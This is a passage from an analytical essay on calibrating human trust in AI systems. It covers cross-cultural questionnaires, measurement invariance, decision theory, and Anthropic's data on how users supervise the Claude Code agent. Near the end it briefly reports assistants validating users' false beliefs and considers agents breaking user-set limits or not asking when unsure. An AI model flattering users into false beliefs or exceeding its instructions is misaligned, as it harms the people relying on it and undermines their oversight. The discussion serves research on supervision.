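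Although Japanese respondents to the 1994 questionnaire trusted people in general less than Americans did, the distinction suggests that they may have been equally confident that the people they actually dealt with would behave well. Lee and See mention the explanation that long-term relationships in Japan are so stable that they make transactions less uncertain and reduce the need for trust. Chien and colleagues similarly cite work by Yamagishi and others for the idea that people can cooperate smoothly without trust when institutions monitor them and punish violations.

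Nobody can shame or fine a program, so assurance about an AI system has to come from the people and institutions behind it. A patient may expect a diagnostic program to work because the hospital would face a lawsuit if it didn't. People outside East Asia also rely on institutions in this way. Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, not because they know how able a particular engineer is.

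A survey that asks people whether they trust AI could therefore mislead us about how reliable they expect it to be. Suppose one respondent expects a program to be right 90 per cent of the time, because the regulator is strict, but says she doesn't trust it. Another expects it to be right only 70 per cent of the time but says he trusts it, because he finds it clever. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, the person who says she doesn't trust it has the correct expectation.

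Translation adds to the difficulty, because the word a translator chooses for "trust" may or may not also cover assurance. Chien and colleagues gave their questionnaire in Chinese in Taiwan and in Turkish in Turkey. The Taiwanese students' overall score for general trust lay between those of the other two groups. But they scored higher than the Turkish students on questions about how well automation performs, and lower than both other groups on questions about the context of the task. So whether they trusted automation more than the Turkish students depends partly on which questions one counts. In *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, Chien (2016) concludes from studies with about 1,000 participants that the questionnaire works across the three cultures. Whether its scores can be compared between countries at all needs separate evidence.

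These differences give a contextualist good reason to ask what people mean when they say they trust a system, but they do not show that calibration itself means something different in Japan or Taiwan. Trust and assurance both involve an expectation about what will happen, and that expectation can be too high or too low, but the two should depend on different evidence. If a government stopped punishing hospitals for faulty programs, a patient who relied on assurance should expect less of a program as hospitals grew careless. A patient who judged the program by its record should expect less only once that record got worse.

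In principle, cultures could also differ in what they mean by trust. A community might use its nearest word for "trust" for a bond of loyalty that implies no expectation of success. Trust in that sense could not match a system's capability. But members of the community would presumably still want to know whether a diagnostic program would find their tumours, and their expectations about that could be calibrated.

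### Distrust with a good reason

Sometimes a group distrusts a system because it works badly for them. The smallest model that Rathi and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly in English but only 23 per cent in German, which is no better than guessing among four options. German speakers who had used it in German should have trusted it less than English speakers. A researcher who compared only the two groups' trust might attribute the difference to German caution rather than to the model's worse performance in German.

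In other cases people have not yet used the system but know how its operator has treated them. Suppose that a council's programs for assessing benefit claims are of two kinds. Good ones judge 90 per cent of a group's claims correctly and bad ones 60 per cent. In most of the city, nine of the last ten programs were good. In one district, where many residents are migrants with unusual work histories, three of the last four were bad. If people expect the next program to resemble the earlier ones, then before they have seen it work they should expect

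0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87 per cent accuracy in most of the city

0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 60 = 67.5 per cent accuracy in the district

If the new program turns out to be bad for the district, its residents have overestimated it by 7.5 points. An outsider who assumed it would work as well for them as for everyone else would have overestimated it by 27. If it turns out to be good for everyone, the residents have underestimated it by 22.5 points, more than anyone else in the city. Their distrust was not calibrated in that case, but it was still reasonable, just as a doctor can have good reason to distrust a program when all the reports she has seen are bad.

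On Lee and See's definition, the residents' distrust can be both cultural and based on evidence. Culture consists partly of expectations that reflect shared experience, and the residents share an experience of bad programs. Parents may also pass the distrust on to children who never dealt with those programs. The children rely on testimony, which can be good evidence but can go out of date, for instance if the council has since changed its supplier and staff.

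Calibration depends on whether the residents' distrust would change if the program improved and they had a fair chance to find out. They may reasonably give little weight to an audit commissioned by the council if the council's earlier audits missed the errors in their claims. But if an auditor with a good record of finding such errors reported that the new program judged 90 per cent of the district's claims correctly, and the residents still expected 67.5 per cent, their distrust would no longer be well founded.

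A universalist can accept all of this, because the test is the same for the district as for the rest of the city. The contextualist is right that an outsider could easily misjudge the residents by applying a citywide figure to them. If the council treated their distrust as a cultural barrier and tried to overcome it with friendlier leaflets, it might persuade them to trust a program that gets four in ten of their claims wrong. The council should first test the program on claims from the district.

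## Can one scale measure calibration across people, tasks and countries?

Suppose the council tests its program and finds that it judges 80 per cent of the district's claims correctly. The council also asks residents how much they trust the program, and their average answer is 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. These figures for capability and trust are in different units, so whether the residents trust the program too much depends on how the council converts one into the other.

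### Three conversions of the same answer

The simplest conversion divides the average answer by the highest possible one:

5.6 / 7 = 0.80

This equals the program's accuracy, so the residents seem perfectly calibrated. But the scale starts at 1, so a resident with no trust at all would get 0.14 instead of 0. Measuring from the lowest possible answer corrects this:

(5.6 − 1) / (7 − 1) = 0.77

The residents now undertrust the program by 3 percentage points. However, each claim is either valid or invalid, so a program that guessed at random would be right half the time. If residents circle 1 for a program that is no better than guessing, then 1 stands for 50 per cent accuracy, and their average answer becomes

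0.50 + 0.50 × 0.77 = 0.88

which is overtrust by 8 points. The second conversion is better arithmetic than the first, but nobody can choose between the second and the third without knowing what residents meant by their answers.

Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to compare trust and capability directly because they lie on different underlying scales. That is true of most questionnaires, but less true when researchers ask people how accurate they expect a system to be.

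### Questionnaires

Of the 96 studies in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey, 16 used a questionnaire about automated systems that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Others used questionnaires designed for robots or automated driving, and some used just one question. Newer questionnaires are specific to AI. The Trust in AI Scale, for example, has 30 questions and covers integrity and transparency as well as ability.

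This breadth is useful for studying trust but awkward for studying calibration. In Chien's questionnaire, people say whether they agree that a GPS system "is user-friendly". A driver may strongly agree and still expect it to send her the wrong way, so her answer doesn't correspond to any level of accuracy. Esterwood and Robert, whose work Wischnewski and colleagues describe, found that when a robot tried to repair trust after a mistake, people thought it more benevolent and honest, but generally not more able. A total score could therefore rise even though people expected as many mistakes as before.

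*Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, by Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, argues that no single technical measure can capture trust, because trust also involves legal norms and social expectations. But calibration depends only on the part of trust that concerns what the system will do.

### Estimates of accuracy

The council could ask residents how many of the next 100 claims they expect the program to judge correctly. Their expectations and the program's accuracy would then be on the same scale, so the council wouldn't have to convert either one. If residents answer 90 on average and the program gets 80 right, they overtrust it by 10 points.

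*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* used both approaches in its skin-lesion study. Participants filled in the Trust in AI Scale and rated each prediction for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100. To encourage careful estimates, the researchers paid a bonus to the 10% of participants who best estimated the program's accuracy. The average was 0.70 for trust and 0.72 for estimated accuracy. Correlations between the sliders ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so participants may not have distinguished trust from expected accuracy. They may also have saved effort by moving all three sliders to about the same place.

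The average answer on the Trust in AI Scale after the task was 3.89 out of 5, which the researchers converted to 0.73. Dividing by 5 would have given 0.78. They compared the scores with several measures of the program's performance, including accuracy, precision (the share of its melanoma warnings that were right) and recall (the share of melanomas that it caught). Questionnaire scores did not differ significantly from recall in four of the five groups of participants. Slider ratings of trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy that participants had seen. The same people might therefore seem calibrated to recall on the questionnaire and to accuracy on the slider. The researchers suspected that these matches were partly luck. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence of a match.

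Even an estimate in the right unit can hide poor resolution, for example if someone moves the slider to 72 for every prediction.

### Comparing trust with capability

Most of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed gave people systems of different reliability and checked whether they trusted the better ones more. For example, users of a program that is right 90 per cent of the time might rate their trust in it at 5.8 out of 7, while users of one that is right 60 per cent of the time rate theirs at 5.1. Their ratings would reflect the difference in reliability, but both groups may still trust their program too much.

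Some studies instead calculate the correlation between trust and capability, which has a similar weakness. Suppose people expect 85, 90 and 95 per cent accuracy from three programs that are right 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. The correlation is perfect, yet people overtrust every program, the least accurate one by 35 percentage points.

Eighteen papers compared people's behaviour with the ideal behaviour for the task. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, people looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out the best number of images to delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust.

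Counts of delegated images or correct decisions mean the same in every country, which makes behavioural measures attractive for international comparisons. But Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people may delegate work simply because they want less of it. Participants in two countries could expect the same of the aid but delegate different numbers of images because the reward mattered more to one group. The method also works best when people can accept or reject each output separately, as in Schemmer and colleagues' measure of how often people switch to good advice and resist bad advice. Someone in a self-driving car mostly accepts or rejects the whole system, so researchers can record little more than when she takes the wheel.

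### Changing the system

Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust avoids some of these difficulties. The test is to change what a system can do and see whether trust changes too. Suppose the council runs a trial on old claims and secretly lowers the program's accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent. If the residents' average trust falls from 5.6 to 4.4, their trust depends at least partly on how good the program is.

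The test also cancels out some habits of answering. A resident who always circles one point lower than her neighbour will show the same fall as he does. But judging whether trust fell by the right amount still requires converting points into a percentage. A fall of 1.2 points is 20 per cent of the distance from 1 to 7, which matches the fall in accuracy, but 17 per cent of the maximum score of 7, which does not.

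The direction of a change in reliability can matter too. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people whose system fell from perfect reliability to 80 per cent thought it less reliable than people whose system had been at 80 per cent throughout. When reliability rose, people's perceptions did not rise as far. Researchers could therefore conclude that people respond strongly to a system's quality if they only made it worse, but weakly if they only improved it.

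### Measurement invariance

Comparing countries requires a questionnaire that measures the same thing on the same scale in each of them, which researchers call measurement invariance. They usually model a person's answer to a question as

answer = i + λT + e

where T is the person's trust, λ (the loading) is how much the answer changes when trust rises by one unit, i (the intercept) is the answer expected when T is zero, and e is everything else that affects the answer. Researchers test for invariance in steps, each stricter than the one before.

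A scale must first have the same structure in every country, meaning that the same questions group together. Suppose people's answers about an assistant's politeness and its accuracy rise and fall together in one country but vary separately in another. A combined score would measure one attitude in the first country and a mixture of two in the second.

The next requirement is equal loadings. If λ is 0.4 in one country and 0.2 in another, the same increase in trust changes answers half as much in the second country. A researcher who improved a system and raised trust equally in both countries might wrongly conclude that trust rose less in the second.

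Comparing averages requires equal intercepts as well. Suppose λ is 0.4 in both countries, but i is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A person whose trust is 5 will answer 3 in the first country and 2.5 in the second, so the first country will seem more trusting when it isn't. If trust rises to 7 in both, both answers rise by 0.8. Changes in trust can therefore be comparable between countries even when levels are not.

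Equal intercepts would let a researcher compare trust in Turkey with trust in Taiwan, but they still would not show whether trust in either country was calibrated, because that requires comparing trust with a program's accuracy.

### A questionnaire for three countries

Chien tested an 18-item questionnaire for invariance in the drone experiment with American, Taiwanese and Turkish students. Nine items measure general trust in automation, and the other nine measure trust in a particular system. Both sets had the same structure in all three countries.

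Equal loadings were harder to establish. For general trust, a model with equal loadings fitted the data significantly worse (p = 0.024). The main cause seemed to be an item about achieving a higher level of performance, which in Taiwan was less closely tied to the other performance items. When Chien let that item's loading vary, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.57). For trust in a particular system, the model with equal loadings also fitted significantly worse (p = 0.020), and letting one item's loading vary raised the p-value only to 0.050, which is borderline.

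With large samples, this kind of test can reject models for trivial differences, so Chien prefers a fit index that should fall by less than 0.01. It fell by 0.002 for trust in a particular system and by 0.010, right at the limit, for general trust. Students also answered more than once about the particular system, giving 420 sets of answers in each country from only 120 students, which makes the p-values less dependable. Loadings in the three countries are probably similar, but these results are not strong evidence that they are equal.

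None of the 12 models that Chien reports tests whether the intercepts are equal, so the models do not support Chien's conclusion that researchers can use total scores to compare levels of trust between cultures. The American students averaged 3.69 out of 5 for general trust, the Taiwanese 3.48 and the Turkish 3.26, but the differences could come partly from how students in each country use the scale.

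Translation could also have contributed. The general questions asked about smartphones, as a familiar example of automation, but the Turkish version says "cep telefonu", which means any mobile phone. The largest gap between countries was on three questions about the information a phone provides, where the Americans averaged 4.02 and the Turkish students 3.07. Most Turkish students probably pictured a smartphone, but anyone who pictured an older phone had good reason to give a lower score.

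Removing items can also make a questionnaire comparable. Chien began with 50 items and dropped those that did not fit their intended groups. For general trust, this removed all the items about the purpose of automation, because people's answers to them were not consistent enough. If cultures differ most in what they think automation is for, the final questionnaire would miss that difference.

The scores predicted behaviour only weakly. Their correlation with how often students followed the software's advice about targets was 0.18 in the United States, 0.19 in Taiwan and 0.06 in Turkey. Their correlation with accepting new routes without seeing the predicted collision was 0.27, 0.17 and 0.44. The differences between countries are weak evidence, because the figures for routes come from only about 60 sets of answers per country.

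### A starting score and a threshold

The difficulties matter in practice when software has to detect overtrust and undertrust during a conversation. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that does this and tried it with 15 people on hiring, financial or legal tasks. The software keeps scores from 0 to 1 for the person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, subtracts the second from the first, and reports overtrust or undertrust when the gap exceeds a threshold.

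Ding and colleagues set the chatbot's starting score at 0.925, its underlying model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They calculated each person's starting score from answers on a scale from 1 to 7, counting the lowest possible answer as zero. These scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so all 15 sessions started in undertrust before anyone typed anything. A person doing the hiring tasks would have needed an average answer of almost 6.1 out of 7 to avoid this. If the researchers had set the chatbot's starting score at 0.45, all 15 sessions would have started in overtrust.

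A chatbot's high score on a general test does not show that it is good at weighing evidence in an employment dispute. An answer of 5 out of 7 does not mean that someone expects the chatbot to be right two times in three. Ding and colleagues also failed to reverse the starting questionnaire's scores for questions about risk aversion and concern for privacy, as they acknowledge, so people who worried more got higher trust scores.

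Ding and colleagues set the threshold lowest for legal tasks, at 0.06, and highest for hiring, at 0.08, because they wanted the software to react sooner when the risk was greater. But the gap exceeded the threshold least often in legal tasks, at 64 per cent of steps, compared with 69 per cent in hiring and 82 per cent in finance. With a single threshold of 0.07, the figures would have been 60 per cent for legal tasks, 76 per cent for hiring and 82 per cent for finance. They conclude that a gap of a given size does not mean the same thing in every context.

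The people doing legal tasks may have been better calibrated, in which case fewer warnings would be correct. The scores cannot show whether this is true, because observers set the chatbot's score using their own judgement of its answers. They also changed it before the person had seen the answer. In one session, an observer recorded a fault and lowered the chatbot's score to 0.49 while the person's trust was 0.88, so the software reported severe overtrust in an answer the person had not yet read. After the person read it, their trust score fell to 0.65.

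Even if both scores were true probabilities, equal gaps could have different consequences. Someone who expects 99 right answers in 100 and gets 92 sees eight times as many errors as she expected. Someone who expects 57 and gets 50 has the same 7-point gap, but sees only about a sixth more errors than expected.

### Which comparisons are possible?

Different comparisons between groups need different evidence, and a questionnaire that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

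| Question about two countries | What an answer requires | Can current instruments answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does trust respond to the system's quality in each? | Changing the system and measuring trust in both versions | Yes |
| Does trust respond more strongly in one? | Equal loadings | Tentatively, with Chien's questionnaire |
| Do people in one trust the system more? | Equal loadings and intercepts | Not with Chien's questionnaire on present evidence |
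| Do people in either trust it too much? | Trust and accuracy in the same unit | Yes, with estimates of accuracy on the same cases |
| Do people in either rely on it badly? | A record of good and bad advice, and the same costs and rewards | Yes, within a shared task |

A researcher could compare the importers in Osaka, Izmir and Pittsburgh by showing them the same 100 customs questions and asking how many the assistant will get right. If it gets 80 right, and the importers expect 70 in Osaka, 80 in Izmir and 90 in Pittsburgh, only those in Izmir are calibrated. The researcher would still have to tell them what counts as right, since some importers might reject an answer that gives the correct code but leaves out the import duty.

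## What if there is no fixed target to calibrate to?

Once the importers agree on what counts as right, someone can look up the answer to every customs question. Suppose one of them also runs a shop and asks the same assistant whether to open another. Nobody can list everything that might happen if she does. She may never learn what would have happened if she hadn't, and she may change her mind about what she wants from the business while deciding. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have extended trust calibration to decisions like hers without examining whether its assumptions still hold.

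### A hiker in the fog

In Benk and Sokol's example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. By the usual measures, he relied on the tool appropriately because he followed correct advice. But those measures leave out whether he should have chosen a path at all, when he could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

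According to Benk and Sokol, calibration requires a known right answer, a standard that stays the same while the person uses the tool, and settled goals and options. "Which path is shorter?" meets all three conditions, while "What should I do now?" may meet none. They call the first kind of problem a small world and the second a large world. In a small world, people can list the possible events and their consequences, and they know or can find out the probabilities. In a large world, they cannot get this information, and some possibilities may not have occurred to anyone. Benk and Sokol add that Savage, who helped found expected utility theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large worlds.

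The hiker's injury is not the best illustration, because his trust in a tool could be calibrated in the ordinary way. Nobody could have known that he would slip, but a mountain rescue service might know how often people get hurt on that path in the rain, and a tool could give him that figure. The importer's problem is harder. There may be records of how many second shops fail, but no record covers whether she wants to spend her evenings on two sets of accounts, which she also has to decide.

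Benk and Sokol also point out that following an AI system's advice is only one way of handling uncertainty. They draw on a list of eight strategies from Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, who would class following such advice as delegating. People might instead follow a rule, such as always taking the fastest route when it rains, or flip a coin, or take a small, reversible step. Calibration helps them judge whether an assistant is good enough to delegate to, but not whether delegating is the best strategy.

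The choice of strategy can also affect how much calibration matters. Suppose an accountant would charge the importer £1,000 to check the assistant's plan and would find any serious mistake. If signing a lease on a bad plan would cost her £80,000, the same rule as for checking any other answer implies that she should skip the accountant only if the plan is more than 98.75 per cent likely to be sound. If she first rents a market stall for three months, so that a mistake would cost only £2,000, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. She probably can't estimate the plan's chances precisely, but a rough estimate may be enough for the stall.

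### Specifying the problem first

Decision theory suggests that when a problem is badly specified, people should fix that before they judge anyone's reliance. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the person had enough information for a perfectly rational agent to work out the best response. Participants in an experiment therefore need to know what might be true, which actions they can choose, how the advice relates to the truth and how the researchers will score the result.

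In one of their examples, people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late. If q is the probability of a delay, a rational person books when

0.5(1 − q) − q > −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q

which means when q is below about 0.36. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, she should book whenever q was below 0.5. So someone who correctly believes there is a 40 per cent chance of delay should book under the second rule but not under the first. Researchers who never tell participants the rule cannot distinguish a person who misused the forecast from one who simply minds delays more.

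Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition. This casts doubt on many reports that people rely on AI too much or too little, although the studies date from 2018 to 2021 and later ones may be better.

Benk and Sokol accept the finding but not the remedy. They object that Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance, which uses the same theory, works only once someone has settled the decision problem, and that settling it is often the hard part. Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers who leave the problem open should describe what people do without evaluating it. Benk and Sokol think this rules out evaluation in the settings that matter most.

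The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hullman and colleagues are setting limits on what an experiment can prove, and they accept that people outside the laboratory have their own goals. They suggest that researchers could first identify those goals and then build them into a later experiment. Both sides also agree that a decision can be sound even if it turns out badly. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry.

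Hullman and colleagues also allow other standards for good decisions, if researchers justify them with equal rigour. Benk and Sokol have not yet justified theirs that rigorously. They would judge a decision by how well its structure represents the person's goals and whether she chose an appropriate strategy, but they don't explain how to tell when a strategy is appropriate.

Still, asking the importer for a scoring rule too early could do harm. She might choose next year's profit because it is easy to measure, and then get an excellent plan for a goal she doesn't much care about. Even *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025), which defends calibration and proposes a way to measure it, calls calibration necessary for the best decision only "with respect to a given goal".

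### Systems that respond to their users

In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee (not the Lee of Lee and See) treat trust as part of a relationship and study the person and the AI together, because more capable systems can also adjust to the person. Much research on trust instead assumes that a person supervises a machine and steps in when it fails, so the main problem is giving that person the right information at the right time. Chiou and Lee doubt that information alone, whether it raises people's trust or calibrates it, will make people and AI work well together in the long run.

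They would look for responsivity in a system as well as reliability. A responsive system, in their sense, can anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. Their five working criteria are that a system should have the resources for its task and warn people when it lacks them, anticipate a person's needs, make clear who is doing what, notice changes in its surroundings, and put shared goals first. A responsive assistant might notice that the importer keeps mentioning her evenings, and ask whether she wants a bigger business at all.

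A more radical version of this view would aim to help people and automation adjust to each other, rather than to calibrate trust. But people can also be wrong about how responsive automation is. An operator who expects an assistant to warn her about missing data trusts it too much if it usually doesn't. Chiou and Lee acknowledge that no instrument for measuring responsivity exists yet, so it would be hard to work out how far off her expectation was. She also needs to know whose goals the system serves, because under their last criterion it should put a commander's goals before hers when the two conflict.

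*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people and robots build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that rises or falls with each experience. Someone with a lot of goodwill towards a robot may overlook an error that would badly shake the trust of someone who already disliked it. The robot can also try to change a person's trust, for instance by apologising or explaining itself. When there is little goodwill, the two may need explicit agreements about how to work together.

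de Visser and colleagues keep the usual target, since they define calibration as bringing perceived trustworthiness into line with actual trustworthiness. What they add is that this happens repeatedly, over months or years. They also define trust repair as behaviour meant to increase trustworthiness as well as trust, so the target itself can move during the relationship.

Goodwill could make calibration worse. If an assistant with a long record of good work deteriorates after an update, a user who excuses its first few errors will take longer to notice the decline, so her trust will have low temporal specificity. The theory doesn't include a way to measure trust, and it concerns future robots with humanlike social abilities, so it offers hypotheses more than evidence.

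### Advice that changes what the user wants

Benk and Sokol's condition that the standard be stable fails when an AI system changes the goals by which its user judges it. Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him find a better-paid job. After weeks of conversation, he decides he would rather have more free time and takes a job that pays less. Of the assistant's ten suggestions, three served his original goal and nine serve his present one. If he expected nine good suggestions, his trust was calibrated when judged by his present goal, but he expected six too many when judged by his original one.

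Neither goal is clearly the right standard. If we judged by the original goal, advice that helped someone discover what he wanted would count as a failure, and Benk and Sokol note that people often form their preferences while making a decision. But a system judged by the present goal could make people's trust look calibrated by steering them towards goals it can easily satisfy. A better standard might be the goal he would still accept if he understood how the conversations had changed his mind. That is hard to measure, and his answer might depend on who explained the change to him.

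There is little direct evidence of assistants changing people's values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, found users who had adopted false beliefs that an assistant had validated. Some had ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages drafted by an assistant and then expressed regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". The study found no comparable cases involving distorted value judgements. But it relied on what users told the assistant, and people may not notice their values changing gradually.

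The false beliefs pose no special problem for calibration. Whether a conspiracy exists doesn't depend on what the user believes, so these users trusted the assistant too much. The people who regretted their messages probably wanted to sound like themselves all along, and the assistant's drafts didn't sound like them. Only a change in values removes the fixed target, and even then some of the advice is easy to judge. For example, the man who changed jobs can still check whether the salaries the assistant gave him were right.

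### Giving an agent more freedom

An AI agent can take actions such as running code or sending messages, and its user has to decide how closely to supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision changes with experience among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

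Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. A researcher would conclude that trust had grown if they counted only approvals, but might conclude that it had shrunk if they counted only interruptions. A user could make both changes without revising their estimate of the agent's accuracy.

These figures do not show whether users' trust was calibrated, because they don't compare what users approved with what deserved approval. Anthropic notes that the default settings required approval for every action, so some people may have been changing them to suit their preferences. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests and start 25 per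 cent of sessions with the requests turned off, and that several plans no longer require approval for each action by default. Approving 97 per cent of requests is ideal if the other 3 per cent are the bad ones, but someone who hardly read the requests could have the same approval rate.

Giving an agent more freedom can also change what a user trusts it to do. She may start giving it long tasks, which it fails at more often than short ones. If she still expects the same success rate, she overtrusts it, even though neither the agent nor her opinion of it has changed. The right level of trust is now lower, but she can work it out by keeping separate records for short and long tasks.

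She also needs to know what the agent does when it is unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. Suppose one agent misunderstands 20 tasks in 100 but asks about 15 of them, while another misunderstands 10 and asks about none. If the user's answers always clear up the misunderstanding, the first agent fails 5 times and the second 10 times. The first is safer to leave alone, even though it understands fewer tasks unaided. This supports Chiou and Lee's emphasis on how systems respond to people. But how often an agent asks when it should is also a rate, which the user can overestimate or underestimate.

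### Staying within instructions

The importer could ask an agent to plan her second shop, but forbid it to sign anything, spend more than £200 or contact her landlord. She can calibrate her trust in its obedience because there is a right answer to whether it obeyed her, even if there is none to whether she should open the shop.

When an agent rarely breaks its instructions, a user needs many sessions to learn how often it does. If it breaks them in one session in 1,000, she has a 47 per cent chance of seeing no violations in 750 sessions. Even if she sees none, the true rate could be as high as one in 250, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. She might accept that rate from an agent that edits her website, but not from one that can empty her bank account. Her past sessions are also weaker evidence if the model or the kind of task has changed since she started.

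An assistant may also follow all of the shop owner's instructions and still produce a plan she would hate. She can calibrate her trust in its rent figures and its warnings about missing information, and, more roughly, in its sales forecasts if the new street resembles others with known sales. But until she knows what she wants from a second shop, its recommendation as a whole has no success rate, so there is no correct level of trust in it. Her trust could still be unwarranted, for example if she signed a lease because the assistant sounded enthusiastic, when it would have sounded just as enthusiastic about any other plan.
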